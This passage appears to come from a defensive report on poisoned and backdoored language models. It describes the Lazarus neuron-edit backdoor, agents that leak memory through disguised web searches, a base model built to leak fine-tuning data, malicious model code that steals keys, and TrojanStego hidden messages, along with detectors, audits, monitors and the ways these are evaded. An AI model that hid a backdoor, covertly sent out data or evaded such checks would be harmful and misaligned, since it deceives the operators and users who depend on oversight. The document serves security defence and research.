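A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks left the backdoor intact. The smaller model's attack success rate went from 94.8 to 96.2 per cent, and the larger model's hardly changed. The attacker ran this training, and it was brief, so the result is little evidence of whether a customer could remove a backdoor with a longer run. The attacker meant it to repair the damage that poisoning had done to normal performance, and it only partly succeeded. The smaller model ended above its clean version on one benchmark and 2 points below on the other. The larger one still solved only 47 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, against 54 per cent for its clean version. A company that compared this checkpoint with the original Qwen model would have seen a drop, but could easily have blamed it on clumsy fine-tuning.

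The backdoor also depended on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. Syros and colleagues made the training traces with Anthropic's Claude Code. The poisoned models ran the payload less often in two other harnesses, with success as low as 37 per cent for the smaller model in OpenAI's Codex. Another version of the backdoor worked only when the harness offered one particular tool. A company that tests a model in a simplified harness could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the full one.

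### Limiting what a deployed agent can do

None of these checks can reliably rule out poisoning, so a company has to plan for the chance that the model it uses is poisoned. Microsoft lists data poisoning among the things a system should withstand under the "assume breach" principle. Syros and colleagues point out that a coding agent's privileges are the only limit on the damage a poisoned model can do. The model can output any command, but the harness and the systems behind it determine whether the command runs and what it can reach, so these limits work even if nobody finds the trigger.

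**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Microsoft advises starting with no permissions and enabling each action explicitly. An agent that fixes test scripts for a chip designer doesn't need to read the layout of the next product, and without that access, no trigger can make the agent leak the layout. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity, an approved list of tools, separate roles for reading and writing, and extra access that expires when the job ends. It also recommends reviewing permissions in combination, because access to email, files and a code repository may each look harmless but together allow an agent to find a secret and send it out.

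The drawback of least privilege is that the agent will sometimes stop halfway through a job because it lacks a permission, and someone has to decide whether to grant it. The limits tend to loosen as people make these decisions. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent broad read access because it is quick, add write access when the work expands, and never go back to tighten either. Least privilege also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing access it needs. For example, a customer-service agent has to read customers' addresses, so a poisoned one can steal them.

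**Isolated execution** means running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only a copy of the project it is working on. A payload that deletes files then destroys only the copy, and a program installed for remote access is lost when the company discards the machine. The agent becomes less useful because it can't easily reach shared tools, licence servers or other teams' code, and staff have to bring its work back into the main system. Isolation doesn't stop a fault that the agent has hidden in a circuit or an analysis script, because staff bring it over with the rest of the work. Only the company's usual tests and reviews can catch it, so they should be at least as strict for an agent's work as for a new employee's.

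**Limits on outbound traffic** are the most direct defense against data theft. If the agent can connect only to a short list of approved addresses, it can't send data straight to an attacker's server, as the payload did in *Malice in Agentland*. But it also can't look up documentation or download software from the open web, so the company has to keep its own copies of whatever the agent needs. Boisvert and colleagues warn that an attacker can plan for a blocked network by using payloads that delete data, change permissions or email secrets through a service the company has approved. A company with valuable files should therefore treat email, shared documents and support tickets as possible routes for stolen data.

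**Logging** lets a company find an attack and work out what the attacker took, though it doesn't stop attacks by itself. Microsoft recommends recording which agent acted, under what role, on whose behalf, what it accessed and what it did. The agent's written replies alone are useless for an investigation, because a poisoned agent can carry out the payload, finish the user's task and mention only the task. In *Kerkoporta*, the trigger and the payload appeared in the agents' step-by-step reasoning, so a record of it could have exposed them, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models' reasoning looked innocent. Logging barely reduces the agent's usefulness, but it takes storage and staff time, and the logs may contain secrets that need protecting.

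**Human approval** requires a person to review the agent's request before the action goes ahead. Microsoft suggests it for high-impact steps such as deleting data, exporting it or changing permissions. It can stop a payload that every automatic check has missed, provided the reviewer sees the exact action, the user's request and the steps that led to the action. It also slows the work down the most. If a company's agents handle 50,000 requests a day and 1 per cent need approval, 500 approvals at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours of staff time every day. Reviewers under that pressure tend to start approving everything, so it is better to ask for approval rarely and make each request worth reading.

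A company also needs a way to shut an agent down quickly. Microsoft recommends practising this in advance, including disabling the agent's identity, replacing its passwords and keys, and reversing what it did. This matters especially for a poisoned model, because a payload may have changed settings or planted programs that remain after the company removes the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds that a backdoor can alter an agent's stored memory, so a company that replaces the model should check or clear that memory before the new model uses it.

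## Changing a few neurons in a finished model: the Lazarus study

Lazarus, an attack that Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026, plants a backdoor by rewriting fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. The researchers measured how reliably the payload appeared and how little the edit changed benchmark scores. They then measured how often AI agents and a statistical detector could find the change without a clean copy of the model for comparison.

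### The attack and its effect on benchmark scores

A neuron in a language model responds to certain patterns in the text by making some next tokens more likely than others. Many neurons have almost no effect on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites the weights of a few of these dormant neurons so that they respond only to the trigger and then make the model write, token by token, a short command such as one that downloads and runs the attacker's program. The trigger can be ordinary text in the user's request or in something the agent reads as it works.

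The researchers edited three open-weight models, with 8, 27 and 31 billion weights. In the smallest, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. When they let this model write freely, the payload appeared in about 99 per cent of runs with the trigger. Without the trigger, it appeared in none of 2,104 runs for one version of the backdoor and in about 3 of 2,169 for another. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, where it succeeded about 84 per cent of the time when the trigger was in text that came up during the task. Most of the study's figures, including this one, come from recorded tasks, where the researchers checked which tokens the model would have written next. They did not let a triggered agent carry out a complete attack.

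The payload also has to suit the harness, because a command in the wrong format does nothing. A version designed to work in many harnesses changed 60 neurons, and its success rate ranged from 26 to 75 per cent in the three harnesses tested.

Zeng and colleagues ran benchmarks on Qwen3.6-27B and two edited versions of it to see whether a buyer would notice the edit. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original got 61.7 per cent right and the edited versions got 57.5 and 60.4. On the 2026 problems, all three scored within half a percentage point of each other. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original solved 41 and each edited version solved 37. Because each model had only one attempt per task, a gap of four could easily be chance, and a company that saw it would have little reason to suspect tampering.

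The edit takes very little computing power, so anyone with write access to a checkpoint, including an employee, could make it. Microsoft had seen no attackers using the technique when Pogorelec wrote about it. But attackers might rediscover it without much difficulty, since Anthropic's Claude Code came up with the core idea in February 2026. The researchers shared the finding with security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months testing the attack and developing defences.

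### Audits by AI agents

Microsoft announced the study in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), which describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents (agents that run on the most capable models). The results only partly support this.

The researchers collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each examined every checkpoint in a separate session of up to two hours. The agents could read the weights and run the model, but they had no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit. Each audit was supposed to end in a verdict of tampered, clean or undetermined. Four audits failed, and these are also included in the last column of the table.

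| Agent | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 73 per cent (83) | 0 | 27 per cent (31) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 per cent (1) | 0 | 99 per cent (102) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56 per cent (64) | 41 per cent (47) | 3 per cent (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 per cent (2) | 93 per cent (96) | 5 per cent (5) |

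Astra found more of the edits and raised only one false alarm, but it never called a model clean. A company using it would get the same answer, "undetermined", for almost every clean model and more than a quarter of the edited ones. Opus 5.5 nearly always reached a verdict, but 47 of the 143 checkpoints it called clean were edited. It called 41 per cent of edited models clean, compared with 93 per cent of clean ones, so a clean verdict reduces the odds of a Lazarus edit by only a little more than half. A "tampered" verdict from either agent is much stronger evidence.

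These figures come from one audit per agent and checkpoint. Repeated audits might catch more, but the researchers did not test this. The edited checkpoints were all variants of the same three models, so the results may not carry over to other models.

An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 shows how such an audit can go wrong. In one session, Claude examined an edited model, found all seven changed neurons and recovered the payload, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons, which made the task easier. In the other session, it examined the clean original and reported tampering because it mistook a normal feature of language models for an attack.

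### A detector that uses only the weights

The researchers also built a detector that applies the same calculation to every checkpoint. Each neuron has three lists of weights. The gate and up weights determine how strongly the neuron responds to the text, and the down weights determine which tokens it makes more likely. The detector uses these lists to calculate five scores for the neurons in the part of the model that Lazarus edits.

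Three of the scores are based on how Lazarus works. They measure whether a neuron's down weights are unusually large, whether those weights favour one token, and whether the gate and up weights point in the same direction. The other two draw on an AI model's analysis of edited checkpoints and identify neurons whose three lists of weights, taken together, are unusually large or small for the layer.

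There is a mathematical reason to expect large weights. If the edit uses one neuron for each token of the payload, Zeng and colleagues proved that every edited neuron satisfies

‖*g*‖ · ‖*u*‖ · ‖*d*‖ ≥ *γ* / √(Σ ‖*h*ₚ‖⁴)

where ‖*g*‖, ‖*u*‖ and ‖*d*‖ are the sizes of its gate, up and down weights, *γ* is a minimum strength for the edit's effect on the output, and *h*ₚ is the layer's input when the model is about to write token *p* of the payload. An edit strong enough to override the model's normal choice of token therefore can't use neurons whose weights are small in all three lists. The guarantee is weaker when an attacker spreads the work over more neurons. The lower limit on the largest neuron then falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of neurons. Whether detection would become harder in practice is unknown, because the test set contained only edits of six or seven neurons.

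The researchers fitted the detector to 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4 per cent) and 3 of the 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent. Each of the scores it combines did worse alone, with detection rates between 71 and 86 per cent and false-positive rates from 10 to 45 per cent.

The test was fairly easy in one respect. The researchers divided the checkpoints at random, so the detector had already been trained on edits made to the same three base models with the same method. The 91.4 per cent is therefore the detection rate for a known kind of edit in familiar models. An attacker who has read the study could put the backdoor in a part of the model that this detector does not check.

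### What a flag means when few models are poisoned

A false-positive rate of 9.7 per cent may sound tolerable, but it causes trouble when nearly all models are clean. If *π* is the share of models that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

If a public hub held 10,000 models, 10 of them with a Lazarus edit, the detector would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 970 of the 9,990 clean models. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The table gives the same calculation for the two agents, counting only "tampered" verdicts as flags.

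| Check | Poisoned models flagged, of 10 | Clean models flagged, of 9,990 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight detector | about 9 | about 970 | 0.9 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 7 | about 100 | 7 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 6 | about 190 | 3 per cent |

The numbers of false alarms are rough estimates because the detector made only three mistakes, Astra one and Opus 5.5 two. With 3 mistakes in 31, the detector's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26 per cent, or 200 to 2,600 false alarms.

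The hub could run the detector first and have Astra audit only the models the detector flags. If the two made their mistakes independently, this would leave about 7 poisoned models and 9 clean ones, few enough for people to investigate. However, the audits could take almost 2,000 hours of computer time, and the assumption of independence is optimistic, since a clean model with a few odd neurons might cause a false alarm in both checks.

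A company choosing a single model is in a better position than the hub. It can respond to a false alarm by picking another checkpoint, whereas a hub that blocked 970 honest uploads would soon face complaints. The company may also have better reasons for suspicion. If it thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a checkpoint from an unknown uploader contains such an edit, a flag from the detector raises that chance to about 1 in 2, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 100. The checkpoint could still contain another kind of backdoor, which the detector was not built to find.

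### Detectors for poisoned adapters

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to LoRA adapters, a common type of adapter that stores its changes to a model in compact form. Its detector classified every adapter in the test set correctly.

The method relies on the shape of the change that an adapter makes. Mathematically, the change to each part of a model is a combination of separate directions, with strengths *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … ≥ *σ*ᵣ, called singular values. The share of the strongest direction is

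*E* = *σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + … + *σ*ᵣ)

A backdoor is often a simple rule that links one trigger to one response, so training on it tends to concentrate the change in a single direction and raise *E*. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches many things at once and usually spreads the change out more. The detector uses 20 numbers per adapter: *E* and four similar measures for each of four parts of the model's attention mechanism, which controls how the model relates the words in a text to one another.

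The researchers built a separate detector for each of three model families, with between 2 and 3 billion weights. For each family, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to build the detector and another 50 of each to test it. Even if a detector flags none of the 50 clean adapters, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a hub with 10,000 adapters could produce about 600 false alarms.

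The perfect score also covers a narrow set of attacks. The poisoned adapters in the test used the same two types of trigger as those used to build the detector, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not try to evade it. They suggest that an attacker could spread the change over more directions, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. Their detector would also miss a Lazarus edit, because it measures the attention weights and Lazarus changes other parts of the model. For the same reason, the Lazarus detector would miss a backdoor placed in the attention weights.

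Tests show that defences often fail outside the conditions they were designed for. When Li and colleagues tested defences designed for one stage (before, during or after fine-tuning) against attacks made at another, the defences rarely worked. The monitor Watch the Weights stopped up to 100 per cent of triggered requests in its developers' own tests, with a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, but it flagged nearly all clean tasks when Boisvert and colleagues tried it on agents. A company should ask which attacks and models a detector's published accuracy covers, and whether anyone has tested the detector on new ones.

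Combining different kinds of evidence may help. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) combines a check of the adapter's weights with a behavioural check, which runs the adapter on a fixed set of candidate inputs. To evade both, an attacker would have to hide the backdoor from the weight check and keep those inputs from triggering it.

### Comparison with a declared base model

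Microsoft's main recommendation is to compare a checkpoint with the model it came from. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Microsoft's security team advises making this comparison before deployment and after every update.

A company begins by subtracting each weight in the declared base model from the matching weight in the checkpoint. If the supplier describes the checkpoint as an unmodified copy, every difference should be zero, and any nonzero difference is reason enough to reject the file. Comparing the two files' cryptographic hashes is a faster way to check whether they are identical.

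A fine-tuned checkpoint takes more judgement because many of its weights will differ from the base, so the company has to check how the changes are distributed. One simple measure is a neuron's relative change, ‖*w*′ − *w*‖ / ‖*w*‖, where *w* is its list of weights in the base and *w*′ the same list in the checkpoint. Fine-tuning makes small adjustments to a great many neurons, since each training example affects many weights a little. Quantization also changes weights broadly, because it rounds them. Lazarus replaces the weights of only a few neurons. In a plot of relative change, those neurons would stand out as a few tall spikes above the small, uneven changes that honest fine-tuning produces.

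Comparing a model's weights with the original's can reveal a backdoor that comparing their behaviour misses. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026), another Microsoft researcher, put a backdoor into Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights, or about 0.0002 per cent. On eight ordinary test prompts, the edited and original models agreed on the most likely next token at every position. The average difference between their predictions was almost 4,000 times smaller than the difference between two copies of an older model, GPT-2, given the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. Comparing the weights, however, revealed a very large outlier.

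Zeng and colleagues tested only methods that work without a base model, so they give no error rates for the base-model comparison they recommend. The comparison should work well against Lazarus in its published form, because the edit changes so few neurons. An attacker who expects the comparison might spread the changes over more neurons or hide them among the changes from genuine fine-tuning.

Comparison is much harder when the backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data. The changes are broad, like those of any other fine-tune, and a company has to work out what the model learned, a problem researchers call model diffing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of translating the difference between two models into a ranked list of words. For the cookery assistant with the custard backdoor, a useful list would have the brand's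 name near the top.

The Lazarus study planted five types of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The researchers trained one type in two ways, giving six backdoors, and made a second version of each that was meant to leave no trace on ordinary text, for 12 test cases. The best method compared the weights and listed words, and in 11 of the 12 cases one of the first ten words named the backdoor's behaviour. This is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A company would have to read through the lists and decide which words looked out of place.

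The study also found a way to evade each type of method. Training the backdoored model to behave like its base on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, but the weight comparison still found it. Rearranging the model's internal units, or limiting the fine-tuning to certain parts of the model, hid it from the weight comparison but not from the other methods. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a company with the resources should compare both weights and behaviour. Rearranged units should be noticeable, because subtracting the base's weights directly from the model's would show enormous changes throughout.

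Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a clean control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the payload, ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model. It had found what the fine-tuning taught the model to recognise, whether or not that was harmful. For the same reason, a chip designer's own fine-tuned model would probably produce a list full of product names and design terms. The company would therefore still have to test whether a suspicious word changes the model's behaviour.

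### When no trustworthy base model exists

The developer's official release may itself be poisoned, and an uploader may name the wrong base model or none at all. A company can fairly easily expose a false claim, because weights from a separately trained model will differ almost everywhere, but it would still have to find the right base. Merged models are also hard to check, because they combine the weights of several others and the company would need trustworthy copies of all of them.

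At a company that trains its own models, an employee who can alter the deployed checkpoint may also be able to alter the stored original, and the two would then match. The company can prevent this by saving a copy, or at least a hash, as soon as training ends and giving control of it to people who have no write access to the deployed model. Signatures can offer the same protection for models that pass between organisations.

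Without a base model, a company can examine only the weights and the model's behaviour, and the results so far are discouraging. Tanveer built a scanner called Neural Sentinel that can work with or without a reference model. It measures the weights, searches for likely triggers and inspects what the model writes in response. On 22 files, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored", and it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". No clean file was labelled "backdoored", but 17 files are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of around 16 per cent. The "suspicious" label was useless for deciding what to deploy, because every clean model received it. Tanveer also developed the scanner on these files, so it may do worse on new ones.

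Removing the backdoor without finding it is no easier. Lazarus uses neurons that contribute little to normal work, so a defender could try pruning (deleting) such neurons and then fine-tuning the model. Zeng and colleagues note that the neurons they edited are candidates for pruning, but they do not show that pruning would remove the payload. The payload survived when Tanveer pruned the backdoored Phi-2 at a setting of 1 per cent.

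Most companies can avoid the problem by downloading the developer's original release and fine-tuning it themselves, instead of using a stranger's improved version, so they know exactly which changes to expect. If a company needs the stranger's version, it can ask for the base model, the fine-tuning data and the training settings, and repeat the work itself. Its weights won't exactly match the stranger's, but it can deploy its own copy instead, provided it has checked the data.

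## A base model built to leak the data it is fine-tuned on

A company that downloads the developer's original release of a model and fine-tunes it in-house is still trusting the developer. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed how a dishonest developer could abuse that trust. They planted a backdoor in open-weight models, fine-tuned the models on new data as a customer would, and then recovered much of that data by prompting the fine-tuned models. An attacker only has to send the model prompts and read its replies, and needs no access to the company's network or the fine-tuned weights.

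### How the backdoor works

Fine-tuning data usually consists of queries paired with answers. Suppose the cookery publisher fine-tunes a base model on 5,000 letters from readers, each paired with an editor's reply. Before releasing the model, the provider had trained it to repeat queries from its training data when given a secret instruction. At first the model can repeat only the provider's own queries. After the publisher fine-tunes it, the same instruction starts to make it repeat the readers' letters.

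The secret instruction is the trigger and the company's data is the payload, so the provider doesn't know in advance what the payload will contain. The researchers think the model learns a general link between the instruction and whatever queries it has been learning. They checked this by comparing the words a fine-tuned model was likely to write after the instruction with the words it had learned to expect in real queries. In one example, the backdoor reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.61 to 0.11. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.)

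The attack targets queries because they are harder to replace than answers, which anyone with a good query can get from another model. In a chip designer's data, the query might be the full description of a circuit and the answer only a short assessment of it.

### How much the provider recovered

The researchers used two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, and two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, one of general instructions and one that also included questions about finance. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of the queries in these examples also appeared in the data used to plant the backdoor, so the models must have learned nearly all of them during the customer's fine-tuning.

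In the practical setting, the provider doesn't know how the company's queries begin, so it tries common opening words from public datasets and collects 2,000 outputs for each plausible one. In the best case, it recovered 76.3 per cent of the queries word for word. In the ideal setting, the provider knows every opening word and how many queries start with it, and it recovered 94.9 per cent from the largest model.

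A model can leak its fine-tuning data even if nobody has tampered with it. The researchers gave the same instruction to an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on the general dataset, and recovered 9.1 per cent of the 5,000 queries, or about 455. They recovered 39.6 per cent, or about 1,980, from the backdoored version. A company that lets outsiders use a model fine-tuned on secrets therefore takes some risk even if the model's provider is honest.

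The recovery figures count a query as recovered if it appears anywhere in the outputs, which also contain many invented queries. To measure accuracy, the researchers scored each output by its match ratio, 2|*p*| / (|*x*| + |*r*|), where *r* is the output, *x* is the real query that shares the longest beginning with it, *p* is that shared beginning, and the bars stand for length. The average for backdoored models was between 20 and 50 per cent, so a typical output started like a real query and then diverged from it. Text that a model produces repeatedly is more likely to be genuine, but the provider can't be sure. Invented queries may matter little to a thief who wants data for training another model, but they matter more to one who wants a single correct process setting.

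The attack also takes many requests. Generating 2,000 outputs for each of fifty opening words takes 100,000 requests, and the best result in the ideal setting took about a million. A company could slow the attack by limiting requests per user or looking for long runs of similar ones, although an attacker with many accounts could spread the requests out. The researchers tested other defences but not request limits.

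A buyer would have little chance of noticing the backdoor beforehand, because the backdoored models scored within one percentage point of the originals on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Hiding the name of the base model may not help. The researchers added a second backdoor that makes a model identify itself, and after fine-tuning it worked in 99 per cent of attempts on one model and 81 per cent on another.

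### A later test with much lower recovery

Furukawa and Oprea reran the attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* and recovered far less data than the original study. On maths and coding problems, four backdoored models leaked between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent of the queries, even though the test counted matches with small differences in wording. On the original study's finance dataset, they leaked 1.0 to 5.7 per cent, and both Qwen models leaked less with the backdoor than without it.

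Differences in set-up probably explain some of this gap. Furukawa and Oprea collected an average of 100 outputs per opening word on the finance data, against 2,000 in the original study, and trained for three passes through the data instead of five. The maths and coding queries were also longer, so there was more to reproduce. But when they made ten times as many requests with an attack of their own, its recovery rate only tripled, from 6.5 to 19.3 per cent, so the number of requests alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The figure of 76.3 per cent is what is possible in favourable conditions, not the loss a company should expect.

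Furukawa and Oprea designed an attack that an outsider can carry out without a dishonest provider, by contributing poisoned examples to fine-tuning data that the company collects from its users. When 50 of about 5,000 examples were poisoned, recovery of fine-tuning data from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights rose from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent. The best of four filters caught only 39 per cent of the poisoned examples. A company that trains on conversations that customers submit should therefore keep its own secrets out of the same training run.

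### Whether a change to the training loss closes the hole

The provider's backdoor depends on a detail of fine-tuning that many companies may never have looked at. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. For one training pair, the loss can be written as

*L* = −Σ log *p*(query tokens) − Σ log *p*(answer tokens)

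where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. The first sum rewards the model for learning to write the query, although a deployed assistant only has to write answers. Dropping it, which researchers call masking the query, removes most of the reason to memorise queries.

In the test by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, masking the queries cut the average match ratio on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 29.8 to 5.2 per cent, below the 13.4 per cent for an untampered model trained without masking. The researchers conclude that their attack is infeasible when the company masks its queries.

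Companies should check this setting, because the default varies. The study used a version of TRL, Hugging Face's widely used fine-tuning library, that computed the loss on all tokens by default. According to the *TRL documentation*, the library now computes the loss only on the answer by default for data formatted as prompts and completions. For chat data, users have to turn on an option to limit the loss to the assistant's messages, and that option works only with some chat templates.

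Masking the queries does not protect secrets in the answers, which the model still learns. A company that fine-tunes on plain documents, such as laboratory reports or source code, may have no queries to mask, and the model then learns every token. Masking is also less effective against the attack through contributed data, because the poisoned examples place a query where the answer should be. When Furukawa and Oprea masked the queries, recovery fell to between 0.4 and 1.7 per cent, but in three of four tests it was still slightly higher than without poisoning. Masking takes little effort and is worth doing, but giving strangers access to a model trained on secrets is still unsafe.

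### Why the other defences fell short

A company can test for the backdoor by asking its fine-tuned model to repeat training queries and checking whether it does so unusually well. This worked when the provider's secret instruction was an ordinary sentence. A differently worded request recovered 26.7 per cent of the queries from the backdoored model, compared with 4.6 per cent from an untampered one. The provider can evade this test by choosing a meaningless instruction. The company's request then recovered 6.2 per cent, which looks almost normal, while the provider's own instruction recovered 35.9 per cent.

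The match ratio rose with each of the first seven or eight passes through the fine-tuning data, because every pass helped the model memorise more of it. Adding 1,000 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests had little effect. One model refused the secret instruction about 12 per cent of the time, but the researchers got around this by collecting more outputs and discarding the refusals.

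Differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single example can influence the trained model, did stop the leak. Training satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

where *M* is the training procedure, *δ* is a small allowance for failure, and a smaller *ε* means stronger protection. In practice, developers cap each example's effect on the weights and add random noise. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues did this while fine-tuning a Llama model on maths problems, the average match ratio fell from 50.9 per cent to about 1. But the model's accuracy on test problems also fell, from 14 per cent to between 1.2 and 4.6, and training took about one and a half times as much time and memory. A company would be giving up most of what it fine-tuned the model for.

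*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) proposes a defence that combines the predictions of models fine-tuned on different data, so text that only one of them has memorised becomes unlikely. The defence also resets most token probabilities to those of the base model. The researchers found no visible harm to quality. A poisoned base model, like an ordinary one, was not trained on the company's data, so the method might work there too. However, the researchers designed it for leaks from ordinary models, so a company should test it before relying on it against a base built to leak.

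Comparing the weights with the official release can't help, because the official release is itself poisoned. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest research on filters that keep training data out of a model's outputs. The company is well placed to build one because it has the training data to compare outputs against, but a filter that looks for exact matches would miss a training query that the model had slightly reworded.

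### Secrets stolen through the model's code

Many models come with code that tells a computer how to run the weights. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face's public hub require the user to run such code. They also show that altered code can steal secrets during fine-tuning, even on a computer with no network connection.

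While the company trains the model, the code looks for strings in a recognisable format, such as the access keys that programs use to log in to online services, and makes the model memorise each one under a label. After the company deploys the model, the attacker asks for the labels one by one. Each reply includes a check value that shows whether the model recalled a real secret or made one up, which is hard to tell with the leaky base model.

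The researchers planted invented secrets in data for three tasks (writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails) and fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on it. The secrets made up about 0.37 per cent of the tokens. The attack recovered 98 to 100 per cent of the secrets exactly, and performance on the tasks fell by less than 3 per cent. The method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues recovered none of them, because random strings have no natural opening words that lead to them.

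The amount an attacker can steal this way is limited. When the secrets made up 0.68 per cent of the tokens, recovery fell to 67 per cent on the model with 3 billion weights and 85 per cent on one with 8 billion. The attacker must also write a rule for each kind of secret. The method is well suited to access keys and might extend to other data in a fixed notation, such as chemical structures, though the study did not test that. A long design document would be a poor target.

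None of the reviews the researchers tried caught the altered code. Four automatic scanners raised no alerts, and none of the 30 audits by AI models (20 by Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) identified the theft. The auditors described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. Unlike ordinary malware in a model file, the code opens no connection and only does calculations of the kind that training normally involves. It also hides its effect on the loss shown in the company's training logs. Training took about 14 per cent longer, which would be hard to notice without a clean run for comparison.

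Differential privacy again stopped the theft but again sharply reduced performance, with the model losing more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on tasks that depended on it. The malicious code could also detect this protection and switch it off. Masking the queries would probably not help, since the code reads the tokens as they enter the model and adds its own training signal.

The simplest defence is to refuse to run code that comes with a model. A company can choose models that a standard, widely reviewed library already supports and load only the weights. If it needs a model with custom code, someone should trace by hand what the code does with the training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues say this may expose the attack. They also recommend removing access keys and similar secrets from the data before training, which is good practice with any model.

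### Data sent out through an agent's tools

A poisoned agent can send data out without waiting for the attacker to ask. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, imagine an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant for some profession. The trigger is a combination of ordinary terms from that field, so the intended victims set it off during their work. The agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in a request that looks like a web search. It also answers the user's question, so nothing seems wrong.

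The researchers tested models with 7, 12 and 20 billion weights in three fields: livestreaming, dementia care and the teaching of AI. In more than 94 per cent of triggered requests, the agent looked up the data and sent it. Triggers of two or more words set off the payload by mistake in at most 0.3 per cent of ordinary requests. Scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1 per cent.

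The attacker's server can also send replies that make the agent draw out more information from the user. Companies often filter the text that an agent retrieves, first with a model that ranks passages by relevance and then with a guardrail that looks for injected instructions. When the reply contained an explicit instruction, such as a request for the user's location, it got through both steps 40 per cent of the time with one guardrail and 27 per cent with another. When the attacker instead hinted at the request within useful information on the topic, the rates rose to 87 and 81 per cent. Zhang and Pei calculated how much a longer conversation could reveal, but they assumed that the user keeps answering, so those results are an upper limit.

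These filters inspect incoming content, so they don't catch stolen data leaving in outgoing requests. Besides the limits on outbound traffic described earlier, Zhang and Pei therefore recommend checking outgoing requests for long unreadable strings and preventing any single agent from both reading private memory and contacting the network. They did not test these measures.

### What keeping data on the premises protects

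Running a model in-house keeps a company's data away from the vendor, but it protects the data only until an outsider can read the model's output. Fine-tuning puts part of the data into the weights, so the company should guard the fine-tuned weights as closely as the data and think carefully about who can query the model.

Even text that the company publishes can carry secrets out. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to encode information from their prompts in the word choices of normal-looking text. An attacker who knew the scheme could recover a 32-bit secret with 87 per cent accuracy from one text and over 97 per cent from three. According to *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), the changes in a model's output can be as small as those from ordinary fine-tuning, so classical methods of detecting hidden messages can't tell the two apart. The method is better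 suited to stealing a short password than a chip layout, because 32 bits is only about four characters. At that rate, a one-megabyte design file would take 250,000 texts.

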